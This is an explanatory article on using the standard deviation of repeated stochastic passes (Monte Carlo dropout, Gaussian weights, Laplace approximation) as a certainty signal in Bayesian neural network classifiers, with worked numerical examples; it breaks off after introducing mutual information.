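# The spread of repeated stochastic predictions as a certainty signal in Bayesian neural network classifiers

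## What a classifier's single score leaves out

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a scan to "healthy" or "diseased". It also produces a number between 0 and 1, which people commonly read as the chance that the class is right. Some networks contain parts that vary at random, so repeated runs on the same input produce somewhat different numbers. The average of those numbers can serve as the prediction. Their standard deviation, or spread, which a single score leaves out, can serve as a sign of how far to trust that prediction. A user accepts the prediction if the spread is small and sets it aside otherwise.

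### From input to probability

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer computes an unbounded number for each class, the logit. A logit can be −7 or 30, so one more step has to squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1. With two classes a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function does the squeezing:

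sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.9, and a logit of 10 becomes 0.99995. With K classes there are K logits, z_1 to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into K probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest, 0.67, is the ordinary score if it comes from a single run with any randomness in the network switched off. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. An input that resembles none of the three classes still receives probabilities that sum to 1.

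Developers train the network by feeding it examples with known labels, called the training data, and adjusting the weights so that the correct labels receive higher probabilities. They keep back a second set, the validation data, for choices such as when to stop training, and a third, the test data, for measuring the finished network on examples that weren't used to build it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They assumed, as most such work does, that all three sets come from the same distribution. A test result therefore measures performance only on inputs like those in the collection, though the network may receive other kinds in use.

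### Calibration, and its limits

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of correct answers. For example, nine in ten predictions scored 0.9 should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

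By this measure, Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet, a much older and smaller network. They offered a plausible mechanism but did not establish it as the cause. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss (the quantity it minimises) by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to do so. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number that the developer chooses using the validation data. It cut the ResNet's calibration error to 1.26% without changing any predicted class.

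Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, updated that picture by testing more recent image models, whose scores tended to be too low on familiar data. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with extensive pretraining, classified 86.2% of the images in the large ImageNet collection correctly, but its scores were too low, with a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 0.016, but the correction depends on the inputs staying familiar. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling increased the calibration error of EVA, another recent model, by 0.034. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such models on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error in every model. Whether a network's scores are too high or too low thus depends on the model and the data, so a developer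 has to measure it in each case.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can hide differences in risk between inputs, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Suppose a network scores 100 inputs at exactly 0.9. Fifty are ordinary, and it gets 49 of them right. The other fifty are of an unusual kind, and it gets 41 right. The score is calibrated, since 90 of the 100 predictions are correct, but the error rate is nine times as high on the unusual inputs, and both kinds receive the same score.

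### One fitted function among many

A high score can completely hide uncertainty. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) illustrates this with an idealised two-class problem in which all the training data lie within a limited range of inputs. Training produces one function that fits the data in that range. Nothing constrains the function beyond the range, and at a point far outside it the logit is so large that the sigmoid returns a probability of practically 1. Other functions fit the data equally well but take different courses outside the range, some of them towards the opposite class. The score is so high because it is computed from only one of the functions that fit the data.

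Suppose five functions, constructed for this example, agree on the training data but have logits of 8, 3, 0.5, −2 and −6 at the distant point. The sigmoid turns these into 0.9997, 0.95, 0.62, 0.12 and 0.002. If training happened to produce the first function, the score would be 0.9997. The average over all five is 0.54, which barely favors one class over the other and arguably better reflects how much the functions disagree.

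Gal and Ghahramani's sketch is only an illustration, but a theorem supports it for a large family of networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove it in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. A straight path away from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the logits grow in proportion to the distance, the gaps between them widen without limit, and the softmax drives one probability to 1. This happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights that normally trained networks should satisfy. Temperature scaling does not prevent it, because dividing the logits by a fixed number only makes it happen farther from the origin. The theorem does not directly apply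 to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values cannot, but Hein and colleagues point out that high-confidence predictions on images far from the training data still occur in practice.

### The Bayesian version of "many functions"

"All the functions that fit the data" is a loose phrase, and the Bayesian neural network makes it exact. Each setting of the weights, w, defines one function. In place of a single setting, a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over settings. Before training this distribution is the prior, p(w), which encodes general assumptions about plausible weights. After the training data D it becomes the posterior, p(w | D), by Bayes' rule:

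p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The term p(D | w), the likelihood, measures how well the weights w account for the training labels. The denominator p(D), the evidence, makes the posterior sum to 1. For a new input x, the network's prediction is the average over all settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In a constructed example, a network has only three possible settings, each with a prior of one third, and their likelihoods are 0.010, 0.006 and 0.004. Bayes' rule then gives posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the three settings assign a new photograph probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20 for "cat", the prediction is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.725. Ordinary training would keep only the best-fitting setting, which gives 0.95.

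Averaging of this kind does tame the extreme scores far from the data, at least in part. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class networks whose weights follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the logit for some input has mean m and variance v under that distribution, the averaged probability is approximately

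sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

Far from the data, the mean logit m grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the standard deviation √v, so the fraction settles at a constant. If m and √v are both 10, for example, a single function with logit 10 gives 0.99995, while the average over functions gives about 0.83, and still about 0.83 twice as far out. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that such a ceiling exists even if only the last layer's weights vary. The ceiling can still be high, however. If the standard deviation were half the mean, it would be about 0.96, which few people would take as a warning. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) concede that Bayesian ReLU networks can still underestimate their uncertainty far from the data.

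Nobody can compute the Bayesian average exactly for a network of useful size. The evidence in the example above was a sum of three terms, but in a real network it is an integral over every possible combination of weights, and there are often millions of weights. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) calls this integral intractable. The prediction requires a second integral over the same space, with a run of the network for each combination. Kristiadi and colleagues note that even for a plain linear classifier, the average generally has no closed formula. Practitioners therefore approximate it by drawing a limited number of weight settings from the posterior, or from a simpler distribution that stands in for it, and averaging the predictions over those settings.

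### Dropout

An existing technique for reducing overfitting also provides varied weight settings with little computation. Large networks tend to overfit, learning accidental features of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) proposed removing randomly chosen units and their connections during training. Each unit then has to be useful even when particular neighbours are missing, which prevents the units from adapting too closely to one another. Every removal pattern defines a thinned network, and the number of patterns doubles with each additional unit, so 20 removable units allow 1,048,576 patterns. Training therefore samples from a large family of networks that share their weights.

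Developers usually switch dropout off when training ends. All units then contribute to the prediction, with weights scaled down to make up for the larger number of active units, so the network is again one function that produces one score. Gal and Ghahramani instead left dropout on at prediction time and treated the thinned networks as approximate draws from a posterior. They tested a LeNet trained to read handwritten digits on twelve progressively rotated images of a 1. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Over 100 runs, the softmax output for the middle images scattered across almost the entire range from 0 to 1, although a single run could have returned a high probability for the wrong digit. Because the experiment used only one digit and one small network, it is more a demonstration than a test.

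### Two kinds of doubt

Disagreement between functions captures only one reason why a prediction may be wrong. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) uses two examples to distinguish the two main reasons. The first is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and which more data could remove. A network trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and a single cat does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and the solution is to add pictures of cats and train again. The second is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is. When someone measures a table several times with a ruler, the readings differ slightly because the markings never line up perfectly with the edge, and further readings do not make the ruler more precise.

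In classification, data uncertainty can arise when an input is ambiguous, such as a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Careful people will disagree on how to label it, and the resulting variation in labels is label noise, one form of data uncertainty. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research that established that such disagreement carries information about how ambiguous the task is.

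A single probability either mixes the two kinds of doubt or misses one of them. Two more constructed inputs, a scrawl and an unfamiliar symbol, show how. Every function that fits the training data returns 0.5 for the scrawl. For the symbol, half of the functions return 0.99 and half return 0.01. The Bayesian average is 0.5 for both inputs, though more training data could resolve the doubt about the symbol and would not help with the scrawl. The ordinary score, which comes from one fitted function, is also 0.5 for the scrawl, but for the symbol it is a misleadingly confident 0.99 for one class or the other, depending on which function training happened to produce.

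The difference matters when someone has to act on the output. Gal and Ghahramani mention a post office that sorts letters by zip code and could hand the doubtful ones to a person. Guo and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic network should pass control to doctors when its confidence is low. People don't have time to check every prediction, so they have to decide which ones to use without a check. A rule based on the score will let through wrong predictions that have high scores.

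## From repeated passes to a mean and a standard deviation

Monte Carlo dropout computes the mean prediction and the spread from repeated passes. A pass is one run of the trained network with its random parts freshly drawn. For a single input x the procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network with dropout, or take one that has already gone through such training.
2. Leave dropout on and draw a new mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which units stay in the network and which drop out.
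3. Run the network on x with that mask, turn the logits into probabilities, and record the probability of each class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with a new mask each time, until there are T passes.
5. For each class, calculate the mean prediction p̄ and the spread s.
6. Predict the class with the highest mean prediction. Accept the prediction if that class's spread is below the threshold θ, and set it aside otherwise.

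If p_t is the probability that pass t gives to a class, the formulas for step 5 are

p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_T) / T

s = √( [ (p_1 − p̄)² + … + (p_T − p̄)² ] / T )

Two constructed inputs show what the standard deviation adds to the mean. On input A, a two-class network makes ten passes and gives the predicted class probabilities of 0.91, 0.88, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.93, 0.89, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.82. These sum to 9.00, so p̄ is 0.90. The squared differences from 0.90 sum to 0.0140, so s is √0.0014, or 0.037. On input B, the same network gives 0.99 in eight passes and 0.54 in the other two. The mean is again 0.90, but the squared differences sum to 0.324, so s is √0.0324, or 0.18. With a threshold of 0.10 on s, chosen only for this example, the user accepts A and sets B aside, whereas any rule based on the mean alone would treat them the same.

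### Details of the calculation

Some authors divide by T − 1 instead of T. Dividing by T gives the standard deviation of the recorded numbers. But those numbers are only a sample of all the passes the network could make, and they lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one. Dividing by T − 1 corrects for this, so that s² is right on average as an estimate of the variance over all possible passes. T − 1 is therefore the better choice if s is meant to describe the network's behaviour over all masks, and T is enough for describing the recorded passes. The variance formula of Gal and Ghahramani uses T. The choice makes little difference in practice. With T − 1, the spread of A rises from 0.037 to 0.039 and that of B from 0.18 to 0.19, and with 100 passes the change is half a percent. A user should use the same divisor when choosing the threshold and when applying it.

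The position of the divisor matters much more. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, used 100 passes per image to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their printed formula has 1/(T − 1) outside the square root, apparently a misprint. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, and with 100 passes the printed formula can't give more than about 0.05. Yet they report a spread of 0.14 for an image that the network correctly labelled healthy (mean prediction for "diseased" 0.36) and 0.27 for one that it wrongly labelled diseased (mean 0.68). Anyone who copies the printed formula will get spreads that shrink towards zero as the number of passes grows.

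The order of steps 3 and 5 also matters, because the network has to turn logits into probabilities on every pass before any averaging. For input B, the eight passes at 0.99 and the two at 0.54 have logits of about 4.60 and 0.16. Averaging the ten logits first gives 3.71, which the sigmoid turns into 0.976, well above the correct mean prediction of 0.90. The eight confident passes would then have too much influence on the result.

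How much work the method takes depends on the network. *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) lists as an advantage that the architecture needs no modification. This is true of networks that already contain dropout, but many do not. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) started from a convolutional network and inserted dropout layers throughout before training it. The Python package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) can insert random layers into an existing model automatically. The weights still have to adapt to the units that dropout removes, which can be difficult. Leibig and colleagues began with weights from a network that had no dropout between its convolutional layers, and training had trouble converging when they removed more than a fifth of the units. The dropout rate affects the certainty signal as well as training, because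 it changes the size of the spread.

### Why the passes count as draws from a posterior

So far this is only a recipe for producing varied outputs. Gal and Ghahramani call it approximate Bayesian inference because a random mask amounts to a random draw of the weights. Removing a unit has the same effect as setting every weight that leads out of it to zero. The weights of layer i in one pass are therefore

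W_i = M_i · diag(z_i)

where M_i is the matrix of trained weights and z_i is the mask, with a 1 for every unit that stays. Suppose a unit has outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.3 and stays with probability one half. Half of all passes then use the pair (0.8, −0.3), and the other half use (0, 0). Taken over all masks and layers, this is a probability distribution over settings of the weights, written q(w).

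Any network with dropout has such a distribution. The Bayesian claim is that ordinary training pulls q towards the posterior p(w | D). The general technique is variational inference, which takes a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise:

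KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w | D) ] dw

The posterior itself is out of reach, but Bayes' rule splits the divergence into three parts:

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D)) = −∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + log p(D)

The last part, the logarithm of the evidence, is the intractable one, but it does not depend on q. Minimising the first two parts therefore minimises the whole.

Both of those parts turn out to be things that developers minimise anyway. The first is the average loss on the training labels when the weights come from q. Dropout training estimates it without bias, by drawing one mask for each training example and computing the loss with that mask. The second penalises any q that strays from the prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, Gal and Ghahramani show that for layers with many units it is approximately a constant plus a weighted sum of the squared trained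 weights. Developers know that sum as weight decay, a penalty they routinely add to the loss to keep weights small. The two objectives coincide if the strength of the weight decay, λ, satisfies

λ = r l² / (2N)

for a classifier, where r is the probability that a unit stays, N is the number of training examples and 1/l is the standard deviation of the prior. In a constructed case with 50,000 examples, r = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, l² comes to 20, so the prior expects weights of roughly 0.2 in size. A developer who picked λ because it gave the best validation accuracy has thus also picked a prior, probably without intending to.

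The posterior is that of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a covariance function that specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into the next. Gal and Ghahramani start from a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random units, and replace it with a finite average whose terms become the hidden units of an ordinary network layer. The nonlinearity in these units therefore determines which functions are plausible under the model. When they trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them on dates beyond the training data, the uncertainty kept growing with distance for ReLU units but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose output levels off. They note that dropout can also be interpreted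 directly as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, without the Gaussian process.

The derivation has a weak point, which Gal and Ghahramani address openly but briefly. Dropout sets each group of weights either to exactly zero or to exactly its trained values. A bell-shaped prior gives no probability to any exact point, so strictly speaking the KL divergence is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani replace the points with bell-shaped distributions so narrow (a width of 10^−33, for example) that a computer treats them as points. The divergence is then enormous but finite, and the enormous part is constant, so it does not affect training. Training finds the best member of the dropout family, but by this measure even that member is far from the posterior. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect disagreement between passes to carry information about model uncertainty. It cannot guarantee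 that the spread has the size the true posterior would give it, which has to be tested on data.

Practice also departs from the theory in where dropout is applied. The derivation requires it before every layer of weights, but *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) applies it only before the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet, and the network in Gal and Ghahramani's rotated-digit experiment also had it in one place near the end. By their account, such a network is Bayesian in some layers and keeps a single fitted setting of the weights in the rest, so all its passes share any mistakes the fixed layers make. However, in *Bayesian SegNet* (2015), a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a scene, dropout in every part of the network was too strong a constraint and worsened the fit to the training data.

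### The noise term that classifiers leave out

Gal and Ghahramani's variance formula has a term that is missing from the formula for s. For regression, where the network predicts a quantity such as a temperature, they estimate

variance = 1/τ + (variance of the T outputs)

The constant 1/τ is the noise in the measurements. Even if every pass predicted 20 degrees, a thermometer would sometimes show 19 or 21, so the uncertainty in a forecast of the next reading has to include this noise.

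A classifier has no separate measurement noise of this kind. In the classification version of their model, Gal and Ghahramani set the noise on the logits to zero, and chance enters only when the label is drawn according to the probabilities. A pass that gives 0.7 already expresses that chance: three labels in ten will go the other way. One could still compute the total variance of the label, counted as 1 if the predicted class is right and 0 if it is wrong. It splits exactly into two parts:

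p̄(1 − p̄) = s² + average over passes of p_t(1 − p_t)

For input A this is 0.09 = 0.0014 + 0.0886, and for input B it is 0.09 = 0.0324 + 0.0576. The total is the same for both because it depends only on the mean prediction. Adding the noise back would erase the difference that the repeated passes are run to measure, so classifiers use s alone.

### Gaussian weights and the Laplace approximation

Dropout is one way to make passes differ. The random weights can also come from other approximations to the posterior, two of which are common, and the formulas for p̄ and s stay the same.

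The first gives every weight its own bell curve. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a training method for this called Bayes by Backprop, in which the network stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight in place of a single value. On every training step it draws each weight as

w = μ + σε

with ε a fresh random number from the standard bell curve, computes the loss, and adjusts both μ and σ to reduce it. The objective is the same pair of terms as before, the average loss plus the divergence of q from the prior. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that with a prior centred on zero, the divergence again acts like weight decay on the means. It also grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which stops training from turning the bell curves back into single values. A weight that the data determine precisely ends up with a small σ, and one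 that hardly affects the loss keeps a σ close to that of the prior. At prediction time, each pass draws all the weights anew.

The Laplace approximation leaves training alone and starts from the finished network. Training has brought the weights to a point where the posterior is roughly at a peak. Near a peak, the logarithm of the posterior looks like an upside-down parabola, and a distribution whose logarithm is a parabola is a bell curve. Its width follows from how sharply the parabola bends. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, used a version of the form

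q(w) = N( ŵ, (diag(G) + λI)^−1 )

Here ŵ is the trained setting, G is an estimate of the curvature from the training data, and λ is the precision of the prior, which keeps the variance finite where the data don't constrain the weights. Keeping only the diagonal of G means treating all weights as independent. In a made-up example, a weight with a trained value of 0.8, a curvature of 60 and λ = 40 has a variance of 1/100, so each pass draws it from a bell curve around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a real network the curves can be far narrower. Denoodt and Hess fitted the approximation to a publicly available ResNet-18 and chose λ = 300,000 because it gave the best probabilities on 1,000 images set aside for choosing it. With that value, no weight can have a standard deviation above 0.002. A single bell curve around one trained setting also leaves out quite different settings that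 fit the data equally well.

The three methods differ mostly in what they require before the first prediction. Dropout adds no stored numbers, and many networks train with it anyway. Gaussian weights typically double the number of parameters, and Gal and Ghahramani object that they also take longer to train without improving on existing techniques. In their own comparison, dropout gave the held-out values a higher likelihood than an older variational method did on all ten regression datasets. This only partly supports their objection, because the older method was not Bayes by Backprop and regression results are weak evidence about the spread of class probabilities. The Laplace approximation needs no retraining, so it is attractive for a network that somebody else has trained. It does require the training data (Denoodt and Hess computed the curvature from 50,000 images), a search for λ, and,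 in its diagonal form, one extra stored number per weight.

All three methods need T passes at prediction time. Valdenegro-Toro considers this extra computation the main drawback of sampling methods, though he says they generally give better uncertainty estimates than the alternatives. Prediction time grows almost in proportion to T. Denoodt and Hess measured 0.125 seconds per image for 30 passes and 0.813 seconds for 200 on a data-centre graphics processor. Leibig and colleagues needed less than 0.2 seconds for 100 dropout passes, run one after another on consumer graphics cards, but they used a different network, so these figures don't show which method is faster.

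Two shortcuts favour dropout. First, the passes do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them as a batch of T copies of the same input, each with its own mask. This takes hardly longer than one pass as long as the hardware has room, though the amount of computation is the same as for T separate passes. Batching is more awkward with Gaussian weights or a Laplace approximation over the whole network, because each copy would need its own full set of weights. Second, if the randomness is confined to the last layer, the earlier layers need to run only once. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, that layer connects 512 numbers to ten classes, so the 20 passes can take little more computation than one.

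### More than two classes

With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so both classes have the same spread. With K > 2 classes, each class has its own spread, and the user has to reduce the K spreads to one number. Three options are the spread of the predicted class, the average variance over all classes, and the share of passes whose top class differs from the majority's. The constructed inputs in the table show how far these measures can diverge.

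| Probability of the predicted class | Spread of the predicted class | Average variance over classes | Share of passes that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.037 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| Input B | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0 |
| 0.96 nine times, 0.36 once | 0.18 | 0.0324 | 0.1 |
| 0.52 six times, 0.49 four times | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |
| Always 0.60; the other 0.40 alternates between two rival classes | 0 | 0.0267 | 0 |

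The spread of the predicted class's probability is the most directly relevant to whether to accept that class. It ignores variation among the other classes, as in the last row, where the predicted class's probability is stable across passes and only the runner-up is uncertain. This seems right for accepting or rejecting the predicted class, but wrong for a doctor who wants to know which other disease to rule out. The predicted class has to be chosen once, from the mean predictions, and then followed through all the passes. It is an easy programming error to use the highest probability in each pass instead. If half the passes give "cat" 0.95 and the other half give "dog" 0.95, the standard deviation for either class is 0.45, but the standard deviation of the highest probability is zero because it is 0.95 in every pass.

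*Bayesian SegNet* used the variance averaged over classes as its overall measure. This average registers shifts in probability between competing classes, but its size depends on the number of classes. If input B came from a 100-class problem in which only two classes had non-negligible probability, the average variance would fall from 0.0324 to 0.00065 even though the passes behaved identically. Within one classifier, dividing by K doesn't change how inputs are ranked, because K is the same for all of them. But a threshold chosen for a problem with fewer classes would accept almost every input if it were reused here.

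The share of disagreeing passes counts votes and ignores the probabilities behind them. Input B gets a zero, since even its two doubtful passes put the predicted class narrowly ahead. The near-tie in the fourth row gets 0.4, although its passes barely differ. *Bayesian SegNet* also tried the agreement between passes as a measure and found the result "more binary" than the variance, as one would expect from counting votes. But the second and third rows of the table have the same mean prediction, 0.90, and the same spread, and only the vote count shows that one pass in the third row ranked another class first. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) objects more generally that a standard deviation measures variation but does not describe the whole distribution of the passes.

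Some evidence on how such summaries compare comes from a different task, selecting which images a person should label next. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) started with 20 labelled handwritten digits and repeatedly added the ten images for which the network's predictions were most uncertain. Ranking images by their standard deviation averaged over the ten classes took 695 labelled images to reach a 5% test error, not much better than the 835 needed with random selection. Ranking by the variation ratio took only 295. Gal and colleagues called the averaged standard deviation "ad-hoc", and it looks like a poor summary based on this result.

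Gal and colleagues define the variation ratio as 1 minus the highest mean prediction, although it is usually described as a count of disagreeing votes. Their version is 0.10 for both A and B, so the winning measure in their experiment did not use disagreement between passes. Disagreement was still useful in mutual information, which compares how undecided the mean prediction is with how undecided the individual passes are, and which needed 335 images. The weak result therefore counts more against the averaged standard deviation than against the idea of measuring how passes differ. *An Exploratory Analysis of Multi-Class Uncertainty Approximation in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a master's thesis, found that ad hoc summaries for many classes did work adequately, though less well than the established measures. A summary that does badly at choosing images to label may still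 do well at deciding which predictions to accept, because the first task requires finding what the network can learn from and the second requires finding where it is right.

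## What a small standard deviation does and does not say

A small spread means that the passes agree with each other, but the prediction can still be wrong. Suppose a network learns to predict coin tosses from photographs of the coin taken before each throw. The photographs contain no information about the outcome, so after enough training examples every pass gives "heads" a probability of 0.50, and the spread is 0. A user who accepts every prediction whose spread is below some threshold would accept all of these, and half of them would be wrong.

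More data can shrink the standard deviation without making the outcome easier to predict. In a simpler Bayesian model, the only unknown is the coin's chance of heads, and every value is equally plausible beforehand. If half the tosses come up heads, the posterior for that chance has a standard deviation of 0.14 after ten tosses, 0.016 after 1,000 and 0.0016 after 100,000. With a threshold of 0.10, the user would set the prediction aside after ten tosses and accept it after 1,000, though the next toss is just as unpredictable.

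Much the same can happen with real networks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lowered the resolution of handwritten digits and small photographs step by step, down to about three by three pixels. Accuracy plummeted. Yet the disagreement between ten separately trained networks, or between ten draws from a Laplace approximation, mostly stayed very low. (The exception was the Laplace approximation on digits, where disagreement did rise at the lowest resolutions.)

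### Splitting the variance

The split of the label's total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), from the previous section takes two lines of algebra to prove:

average of p_t(1 − p_t) = p̄ − average of p_t²

s² = average of p_t² − p̄²

Adding the two lines cancels the average of p_t² and leaves

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_t(1 − p_t) + s²

This identity is an instance of the law of total variance, which *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The average of p_t(1 − p_t) is the label noise, the uncertainty that would remain if the correct weights were known. The squared spread s² is the model uncertainty. The identity is exact if s is computed with divisor T.

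For input B, p_t(1 − p_t) is 0.0099 in eight passes and 0.2484 in the other two. The average of 0.0576 and s² = 0.0324 add up to the total of 0.09. For the coin, the average equals the total of 0.25, and s² is 0 because all of the doubt is label noise.

The terms also describe forecasting errors, as Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for the label and is scored by the squared difference between that number and the outcome. Stating 0.90 for input B gives an average squared error of 0.09. If the forecaster first learned whether the true probability was 0.99 or 0.54, the average would fall to 0.0576. The reduction, 0.0324, is s². A small spread therefore means that learning which pass is right would hardly improve the forecast, assuming one of them is right.

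The label-noise and model-uncertainty terms do not separate the two sources of doubt as cleanly as their names suggest. The label-noise term is an average of estimates from the passes, so it is poor if those estimates are poor. For example, a network's passes might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 before training. The total of 0.25 then splits into 0.167 for label noise and 0.083 for model uncertainty, so two thirds of the doubt counts as irreducible although no evidence supports that. Wimmer and colleagues make the same objection to the corresponding split of entropy, and their experiments support it. When they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available examples, the estimated label noise fell in three of four cases, though the real ambiguity of the images had not changed. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) points out that more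 data can improve the estimate of label noise without reducing the noise itself.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) tested whether label noise and model uncertainty can be estimated separately by replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones. Ideally, the estimated label noise should rise and the model uncertainty should not change. In a Bayesian network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the model uncertainty changed by at most 0.04% for every 1% rise in label noise. In a frozen pretrained network with only its final part made Bayesian, the change was between 0.7% and 1.8%. The paper measured model uncertainty by mutual information, which is closely related to s², so the figures may not carry over exactly. Still, they are a warning for anyone who adds a random last layer to an existing network, which is the least demanding way to get a spread.

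### The ceiling near 0 and 1

The label-noise term cannot be negative, so s² can't exceed the total:

s ≤ √( p̄(1 − p̄) )

The standard deviation can be at most 0.5 when the mean prediction is 0.5, 0.3 when it is 0.9, and just under 0.1 when it is 0.99. It reaches this maximum only if every pass gives exactly 0 or exactly 1. For a mean of 0.99, that means 99 of 100 passes give 1 and the other gives 0. A user who accepts predictions with a standard deviation below 0.10 will therefore accept every prediction with a mean of 0.99 or more, however much the passes disagree.

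The spread also shrinks well below the ceiling, because of the shape of the sigmoid. Its slope at a point where the probability is p equals p(1 − p). A small change in the logit thus moves the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, and for passes that do not differ too widely,

s ≈ p̄(1 − p̄) × (standard deviation of the logit)

The formula converts a logit spread of 1 into a prediction spread of 0.25 at a mean prediction of 0.5, and 0.01 at a mean of 0.99. It is a usable approximation. If the logit alternates between one above and one below its centre, the exact prediction spreads are 0.23 and 0.012. For inputs A and B, whose logit spreads are 0.41 and 1.77, the formula gives prediction spreads of 0.037 and 0.16, and the true values are 0.037 and 0.18.

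Comparing A with B is fair because both have a mean of 0.90, but comparing inputs with different means is less fair. For example, suppose another constructed input has a logit that alternates between 3.6 and 5.6, so that its probability alternates between 0.973 and 0.996. Its spread is 0.012, a third of input A's, although its logits vary more than twice as much. Its small spread is partly due to a mean close to 1, and so overstates how certain the prediction is.

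Whether this compression is a defect depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose half the passes return a logit of 5 and the other half 25. The logit spread is 10, but the probabilities are 0.993 and almost 1, and either would justify accepting the prediction. A spread of 0.003 in the probabilities therefore seems about right. But moving from a logit of 3.6 to one of 5.6 cuts the chance of error from 2.7% to 0.4%, a factor of seven. That difference may matter a great deal to someone screening for a rare and dangerous disease, and s barely reflects it.

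The softmax compresses high logits more than low ones, which is also why averaging over passes makes extreme scores less extreme, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023) explains. If the logit alternates between 0.6 and 8.6, again centred on 4.6, the mean prediction is 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Large disagreement between passes therefore affects both the mean and the standard deviation, while moderate disagreement around a high logit barely changes either. The mean thus already reflects some model uncertainty, which matters for rules that use both numbers.

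### Mutual information

Many researchers measure disagreement between passes by mutual information instead of variance. The definition starts from entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of class probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

With natural logarithms, the entropy of two classes is 0 if one of them is certain and 0.693 if both have a probability of 0.5. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes:

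MI = H(p̄) − average of H(p_t)

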